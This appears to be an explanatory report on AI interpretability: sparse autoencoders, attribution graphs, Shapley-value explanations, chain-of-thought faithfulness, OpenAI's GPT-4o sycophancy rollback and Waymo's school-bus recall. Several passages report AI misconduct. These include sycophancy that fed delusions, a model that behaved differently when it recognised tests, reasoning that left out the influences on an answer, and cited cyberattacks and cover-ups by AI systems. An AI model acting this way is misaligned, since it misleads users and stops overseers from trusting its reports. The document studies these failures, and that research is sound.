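Suppose a bank wants software to assess loan applications. A programmer could write a rule to refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income. An auditor could then find that rule in the code, ask why the limit is 40%, and propose a different limit.

To build a learned model instead, the designers choose an architecture (the layout of the calculations), training data such as past loans, and an objective such as predicting which borrowers repaid. The calculations contain adjustable numbers called *parameters*, which start with random values. The training software feeds in a past loan, compares the model's prediction with what happened, and works out for every parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then moves each parameter a little in the better direction and goes on to the next loan. After enough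 repetitions the predictions may be very good, but nobody chose the final values, and the auditor will not find one that means "40% of income".

Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have billions of parameters. They start by learning to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in vast amounts of text.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio explained the result to Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published on openparliament.ca. "It's not a black box. It's a complex box," he said. Anyone with access can look at all the numbers the model computes. People designed how it learns, but it takes much more effort to work out what it has learned. It is still a black box in the usual sense, because seeing the numbers is not the same as understanding them. Bengio also told them that designers can easily find which inputs influenced a decision most. (The next section examines how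 far to trust that kind of explanation.)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with Bengio as a senior adviser, draws the same contrast in its introduction: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". It uses the term *interpretability gap* for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow.

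### Why the numbers are hard to read

As a language model processes a text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers called *activations*, which it recalculates in each layer. Engineers can rarely understand the model by working out what each number stands for, because the units that compute the numbers, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives *superposition* as a probable reason, meaning that the model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

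A very small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a model has only two numbers with which to record whether a text is about cats, is about law, or is in French. It could use these pairs:

| Text | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| About cats | 1 | 0 |
| About law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| In French | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| About cats and law | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| About cats and law, in French | 0 | 0 |

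Drawn on paper, the first three pairs are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To test for a concept, the model multiplies the current pair by that concept's pair, number by number, and adds the results. A text about cats scores 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others. If the model ignores negative scores, only the cat score remains, which is correct. A text about cats and law scores 0.5 for each, so both scores are lower but still positive. When all three concepts occur together, they cancel out, and a French legal text about cats gets the same scores as a text with none of these properties. If such texts are rare, this mistake adds little to the model's overall error, and training will tend to favour the arrangement because it makes room for an extra concept.

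An engineer who looks only at the first number sees −0.5 for both law and French. To tell them apart, the engineer needs both numbers and the three directions. A large model has thousands of numbers for each token and perhaps millions of concepts, and nobody has a list of the directions.

A model can also reach the same output in more than one way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found evidence that the model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and that it also uses a direct association between the words, learned from the training data. The answer alone doesn't show which route the model used. This matters because a shortcut that works for Dallas may fail for a town that the training data seldom mentioned.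 The wolf-and-husky program described earlier had a shortcut of this kind.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers therefore study models as if they had discovered them, although people built them. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, from three organisations in the field, compare this work to biology because nobody programmed the mechanisms inside models or living things.

One of their main tools is the *sparse autoencoder*, which tries to undo superposition. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at some layer. They then train a separate, simpler network to describe each list of activations as a mixture of a few entries from a very long dictionary, and to rebuild the original list from that description. The training minimises

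‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*

where *x* is the original list, *x̂* is the rebuilt one, *S* measures how much of the dictionary the description uses, and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise that use. The entries are called *features*. Finally, the researchers look at the texts that activate each feature most and give it a label. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would have three features and would turn the pair (−0.5, 0.87) into "law, and nothing else".

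By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, the method was producing features that people could label in models with billions of parameters. It is harder to establish whether these features are the concepts the model uses, because nobody has a correct list for a real model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by making artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The test shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input fairly well from the wrong features, though artificial data may differ from a real model's activations in ways that matter.

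Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 on whether autoencoder features help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some of the requests were disguised with *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. The team compared the features with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the raw activations whose weights are fitted to labelled examples. The linear probes were almost perfect, even on 3,850 test prompts from other sources and with unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single autoencoder feature could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the raw activations,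 which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information the task required.

The team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, but did get one benefit from them. The team saw from the features that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, so a probe might have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well.

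A linear probe requires somebody to know what to look for and collect examples of it. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, said his team had found sparse autoencoders good at suggesting explanations when researchers have no idea what is going on. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, he said, simpler tools work better.

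### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how they work together. To find out, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic build a *replacement model*, in which features replace many of the original model's neurons. For a single prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and affects the word the model produces. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram with features as points and influences as arrows. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the least influential points. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained.

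The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by changing features inside the original. In the graph for the Dallas example, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features promoted the answer "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then completed the sentence with "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model does identify the state as an intermediate step, because the intervention had the effect the graph predicted.

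Another graph showed Claude 3.5 Haiku planning a rhyme in advance, which nobody had programmed it to do and which its training method would not lead one to expect. Language models produce one token at a time, but when the model wrote a couplet rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and the model wrote the line towards them. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

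These are the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. In a test on a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. (Ameisen and colleagues left out the easiest prompts, which would have raised the figure.)

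To study a single prompt, researchers make up the difference between the original model and the replacement model with correction terms called error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Sometimes these hide everything of interest. In one case, the model refused a prompt that asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The replacement model is likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs, which are the ones a safety engineer would most want explained.

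The graphs also did not explain the model's *attention*, the part of the calculation that determines which earlier tokens each token draws on. When the researchers asked the model in what year the Second World War ended and offered three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that mark a correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to attention.

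### Complete understanding or useful parts?

Since then researchers have looked for results that are easier to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that features and graphs are complex objects that "don't speak for themselves". In the new method (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one model describes a set of activations in words and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, objects that the model writing the description can invent things, and that nobody can tell which part of the activations led to which words. Other researchers are improving tools that read concepts directly from the middle layers, such as the "J++ lens" that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented in October as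 preliminary work.

Researchers disagree about how far this work can go. *On optimism for interpretability*, by the startup Goodfire, describes the aim as understanding precisely how networks process information and why they produce specific outputs, and cites the circuits and regular patterns already found. Optimists have some good arguments. Engineers can read every number in a model, repeat a calculation exactly and change one part of it to see what happens, whereas a neuroscientist can record only a few of a brain's cells at a time. Researchers have also overcome some obstacles quickly, including part of the problem of understanding attention. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, which is evidence that others see promise in the work but not that it will succeed.

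Nanda once held the ambitious view. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, he now thinks it is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. He favours problems on which researchers can measure whether they have helped. His example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic found no misbehaviour, apparently because the model's activations distinguished tests from real conversations. Without having to understand the whole model, the researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user, and subtracted that difference from its activations. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so they could be informative again.

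Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team long aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the past year has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more.

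*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this shift is risky. If researchers drop every method that fails to beat a simple tool today, they will keep whatever improves a score and may never develop the methods that lead to understanding. The risk is real for young methods. But Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders fairly on a useful task, after many groups had worked on them for years. They reply that a big advance should have produced more clear wins by now.

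For an operator, the two camps differ less than they seem to, because neither has a method to certify how a current model will behave on an input nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks, and a deployer could easily become overconfident after hearing that engineers have "looked inside" a model.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

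Developers who cannot read off what a model does must test it to find out, and they sometimes find out only after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that the new version praised almost any idea a user put to it and even supported delusions. This tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice is called *sycophancy*. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In a longer post-mortem on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

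To update a model, OpenAI has it write responses, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

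An example with invented numbers shows how such a balance can shift. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and the user ratings have 30%, the frank answer scores higher, with 0.57 to 0.55. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.60 to 0.56. The change in weights looks modest, but it makes training favour flattery, even though nobody asked for that.

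Before release, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions, checked it for safety, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. Experts within the company also spent time talking to it, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

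OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few testers' unease. It went with the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward signal. A user who enjoys flattery presses thumbs-up in both. The testers' own sense of how the model should behave was independent evidence. But while Boeing's engineers had at least been able to put their questions about MCAS into words, the testers could not say what was wrong, and nobody could find out by inspecting the model.

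OpenAI does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell whether the testers are good at noticing trouble or feel uneasy about most new models, so it would be too simple to conclude that the company should always defer to them.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can usually correct it and leave the rest alone, but OpenAI withdrew the whole update, including its improvements, and was still working out the causes afterwards.

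OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as grounds for stopping a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it had expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. Users who relied on ChatGPT for advice therefore had no warning that its behaviour had changed.

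### Surprises after a fix

In 2026, Anthropic had to explain its models' actions as well as their words. A report of 9 October on its *Alignment* page covers unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and use inside the company. According to Lindsey, unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems has included cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up actions that were not allowed. He writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in the situation drove its decisions. The growing need for these investigations is another reason he gives for his team's change of course.

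A developer may believe it has fixed a fault when it has not. Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. On 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district then counted five more violations, according to a letter from its lawyer quoted in Transport Topics. In one recorded violation, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

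Waymo told the district on 17 November that it had fixed the problem. A week later, in an email headed *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official cited 19 documented incidents and asked whether Waymo had a suitable fix and would file a recall. Community Impact reported that the company received its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December. Four days later Waymo announced a recall, which for software means an update. According to Axios, it said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service. The recall applied to software released from 20 August until just before the 5 November release, so Waymo evidently regarded the November version as the remedy.

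The fixes did not end the violations. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) notes that Waymo notified the regulator of the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, and lists reports of Waymo cars passing school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to the trade journalist Taylor Ekbatani (2026).

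These records do not establish that a learned model was at fault, because self-driving software also contains ordinary written code and the NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its report in March. The records do show that a developer's confidence in a fix can be unreliable until the fix has had a long trial. If engineers cannot confirm a fix by reading it, they have to count how often the car still fails. Suppose a car has been passing one in every hundred stopped school buses. After the fix, it would have to handle about 300 in a row correctly before its makers could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 1%. Simulations can supply these cases faster than driving in Austin can, provided that they resemble what the cars will meet there.

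On 12 January the software may have worked correctly. The NTSB, relying partly on video, reported that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing, its stop arms were out, and other cars were driving past it. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on.

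## How far can an explanation of a complex model be trusted?

Bengio told Canadian parliamentarians that designers can easily find which inputs influenced a model's decision most. Many tools are meant to show this. For example, a bank's software may show, next to a refused loan application, that the applicant's income counted most. This is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the decision, and it can be wrong about the model. The loan officer could check it by changing only the income on the form and running the model again. If no realistic income changes the result, the explanation doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to do differently.

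An operator may have neither the time nor the access to do this, and then has to trust the method that produced the explanation.

### Shapley values

*Feature attribution* gives each input a score for its share in the output. The best-known scores come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. What a player adds depends on who is already on the team. For example, a second goalkeeper adds less than the first. Shapley therefore averaged what each player added across every order in which the players could join.

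Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a widely used method called SHAP on this idea, with a model's inputs as the players. The score of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *φᵢ* is the score, *F* is the set of all inputs, and *S* is a group of inputs without *i*. The sum (Σ) runs over every such group, including the empty one. The bars count the members of a set, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known, and *S* ∪ {*i*} is the same group with *i* added. The last bracket is what *i* adds to the group, and the fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

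Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way to divide a model's output into a sum of scores that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output. But the proof assumes that *v*, the model's output when only some of the inputs are known, has already been defined. Defining *v* is hard because most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the method has to fill them in with something.

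Suppose a bank's form has two boxes, one for whether the applicant has an account with the bank and one for whether they use its app. In the bank's records, half of all applicants tick both boxes and the rest tick neither. The model outputs 1 if the account box is ticked and 0 if it isn't, and ignores the app box. For an applicant who ticked both, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the boxes.

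One way to fill in a missing input is to draw it from the bank's records without regard to the other box. Another is to infer it from the other box. The table shows the expected output, *v*, under each rule.

| Known inputs | Missing input varied independently | Missing input inferred from the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Account only | 1 | 1 |
| App only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

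Two inputs can be revealed in two orders, and each order counts for half. If the missing input varies independently, learning about the account raises the expected output by 0.5 in either order and learning about the app never changes it, so the account scores 0.5 and the app scores 0. If the calculation instead infers the missing input from the known one, whichever input comes first reveals both and adds 0.5, and the second adds nothing, so each scores 0.25.

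Neither calculation contains a mistake, but they give different answers about whether the app mattered. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used an example with the same numbers to argue for independent variation. They treat the model's inputs as the causes of its output, and the app box has no effect on that output. An applicant who read that the app counted for 0.25 might install it and gain nothing.

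The opposing argument is that varying inputs independently means running the model on people who could not exist, such as a customer who uses the app without having an account. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces this position to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management and object that such cases can inflate the scores of closely related inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that inference also has a drawback, because somebody has to model how the inputs depend on each other, and that extra model can be wrong.

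Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on what the user wants to know. They trained a simple model to predict loan defaults and imagined applicants changing their highest-scoring inputs, one at a time, to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed scores based on independent variation than when they followed inferred scores. In another test, they used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and invented a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The inferred scores identified more of the 40 genes. Closely related genes carry much the same information, and a model may happen to use only one of them, so a biologist wants the credit spread across the group.

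Inferred scores can also serve as a warning. If the ignored box had recorded the applicant's ethnicity, a score of 0.25 would have misdescribed the program but correctly indicated that the account box was a proxy for ethnicity. Chen and colleagues suggest using the scores this way, though they note that simpler checks for correlation can also detect such proxies.

A loan officer who sees "app: 0.25" on a screen cannot tell which of these questions the score answers. Even a score of zero is ambiguous. *Null importance* (2026) explains that its meaning depends entirely on how the method defines *v*. Designers who display such scores should therefore state the definition and its implications. For example, they might tell the loan officer that changing a high-scoring input will not necessarily change the decision.

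### What the scores cannot tell you

People mostly want an explanation to tell them what would happen if something were different. Would a higher income have secured the loan? Would the diagnosis change if someone removed the hospital's watermark from the X-ray? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular scores cannot reliably answer such questions. (A journal published the paper in 2024.)

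The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over some set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients moves step by step from a baseline case to the actual one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each input along the way.

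Suppose a model approves loans based on income alone. It gives one applicant a 60% chance of approval, and the average over all past applicants is also 60%. Completeness requires the score for income to equal the difference between these two figures, which is zero. But a small pay rise could greatly improve this applicant's chance, leave it unchanged or reduce it. The score is zero in all three cases because it depends partly on how the model treats applicants with very different incomes.

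Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any number of inputs. For any behaviour near the case in question and any score, they can construct a model that has both. They then consider someone who looks only at the score and has to decide between two descriptions of the model, for instance that its output responds to an input or that it does not. Let *sensitivity* be the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and *specificity* the chance of correctly finding none, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

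sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Two conditions have to hold. First, the input must be able to vary over a range around the case, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Yes-or-no inputs, like the bank's boxes, do not meet this condition. Second, the family of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour near the case with a simple bend further away, as ordinary neural networks can.

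The theorem concerns the worst-case model, and the scores may be more reliable for a trained one. For linear models, the scores do show what changing an input would do. For very small changes, the gradient, or how steeply the output changes at the input being explained, gives the right answer in any model that has a gradient there. It is also possible to change the input and run the model many times. For a watermark covering ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time without raising a false alarm, provided the output cannot change faster than the pixels do.

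They also tested whether training makes the scores more useful in practice, using small networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores could predict the effect of raising or lowering an input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine only inputs near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, so the results may not carry over to every model, but they are evidence against the theorem applying only to unusual cases.

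In a study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule for excluding patients had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. That conclusion may have been correct, but the Shapley values alone could not guarantee it.

A later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of a model's inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly related. In the bank example, a model that outputs the app box would have exactly the same record as one that outputs the account box, and retraining could produce either. A faithful ranking would have to change if retraining replaced one model with the other, and a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of them. Declaring the two boxes tied avoids the contradiction, but the ranking is then incomplete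 because it doesn't put one above the other.

### Testing the methods

Researchers found faults by experiment before they had these proofs. Much of the early work concerned *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing these maps by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers and drawing the map again. This erases what the network learned, so a map that described that learning should change. The paper's second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels, so that it had no real relationship between image and label to learn.

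The basic gradient map and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which ignores some of the signals that the gradient uses, failed both, and its maps hardly changed when the parameters were randomized. Integrated gradients fell in between, because the values in its maps changed but a person could still make out the bird's shape. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has learned nothing about birds, and found them strikingly similar. A map can therefore look convincing because it outlines the object a person expects to see.

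Later work made it less certain which methods pass or fail. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the images and the task. On specially designed tasks, guided backpropagation passed as well as the basic gradient. Passing is also weak evidence in favour of a method, because a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong things. For most real models, nobody knows what the correct map would be.

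Another reason for caution is that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another. The researchers also compared six methods on four real datasets and found frequent disagreement.

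They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Some of these conflicts may be less serious than they look, since two methods can answer different questions, as the two Shapley definitions do. But people who pick their favourite method are not choosing it for the question it answers.

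*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations. But the methods could come to share the same error, and users would no longer have disagreement to warn them of it.

Engineers can also misread a sound explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 to test whether two tools helped them spot common problems in data and models. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate curve for each input and is simple enough to read directly. The participants over-trusted and misused both tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The results of Krishna and colleagues' survey are consistent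 with these findings, though it was not a replication. If people who build models misread these charts, a loan officer or a nurse is unlikely to do better without help.

### When a language model explains itself

Language models can generate explanations in plain words, so readers don't have to interpret charts. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call it *faithful* if it includes the factors that drove the answer and correctly describes how they did so.

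In the usual test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Young extended the test to 12 models whose parameters are public and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, from 53.9% for a user's stated opinion to only 35.5% for an answer attributed to the model itself earlier in the conversation.

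These percentages cover only cases in which a hint changed the answer, so a rate of 25% does not mean that three quarters of a model's reasoning is false. They also depend on how the responses are classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

An operator may also see less than the researchers do, because many products hide or shorten the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of the cases.

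The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic wrote in its model documentation that hint tests no longer revealed much, because its recent models rarely used the hints. A 2026 post about work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this. According to *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, all thirty models tested, including Claude Fable 5, still followed some incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them comparatively often and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often. But OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, which may have left out mentions of the hints.

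More encouragingly, the same post reports that every model was more likely to acknowledge an incorrect hint than a correct one, and incorrect hints are the ones an operator most needs to hear about. Part of the difference arose because models sometimes find the right answer without the hint, but some difference remained after the researchers excluded such questions. They could not reproduce the 2025 result for DeepSeek-R1, and suspect that the AI model that judged the responses was part of the reason. An older judge, of the kind available in 2025, gave a figure close to the original.

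All these tests put the hint where the user can see it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested conditions closer to those of an AI agent, which also reads emails and files. They asked 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and supplied information about the user's political views or other preferences, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. This information was either a plain summary or raw evidence, such as a browsing history. When an answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning included a stated decision to tailor the answer to it, and counted how often this happened.

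Every model stated this less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by no more than 7 points. Every model also stated this less often when it had to infer the preference from raw evidence. This test is stricter than looking for any mention of a hint, so the rates are not comparable with Young's. But the results suggest that tests with hints in the user's message may make reasoning look more complete than it will be in an agent's daily work.

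Researchers have also found models giving a false account of their method when the prompt contained no hint. Lindsey and colleagues, whose attribution graphs the previous section described, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table for numbers of about that size. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Its answer was correct and the method it described is valid, but it had not used that method.

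Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, conclude that a model's stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is not enough to explain the model unless somebody checks that reasoning. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a reliable account of how the model works and based a method or safety claim on it. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the figures are approximate.

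A model's written reasoning can still be useful evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model that cannot solve a long problem in one step has to write down its intermediate results, so a reader sees part of the actual work. If the model could have answered at once, the reasoning it writes can be unrelated to how it reached the answer. Barez and colleagues themselves recommend continuing to use chain of thought for communication and monitoring. If a model writes that it plans to delete a file, an operator should take this seriously, but the absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that it has no such plan.

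### Checking an explanation by experiment

The most convincing way to check any of these explanations is to change something and see what happens, as the loan officer can. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this check for language models. Their system looks for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, suggests a cause, edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

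In one case, the model Gemma 3 described a short piece of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 responses, it stated that the numbers would run from 2 to 9, when they actually ran from 2 to 11. The code named its two settings "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30 responses. This result supports the explanation that the names had misled the model, which the test could have refuted. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

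Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict the results of such experiments. They gave another AI the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve when it had access to sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders (both covered in the previous section) or a third tool that answers questions about activations. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one had caused the other. The same tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide a particular behaviour. They may therefore be better at revealing that something is present than at explaining why a model gave an ordinary response.

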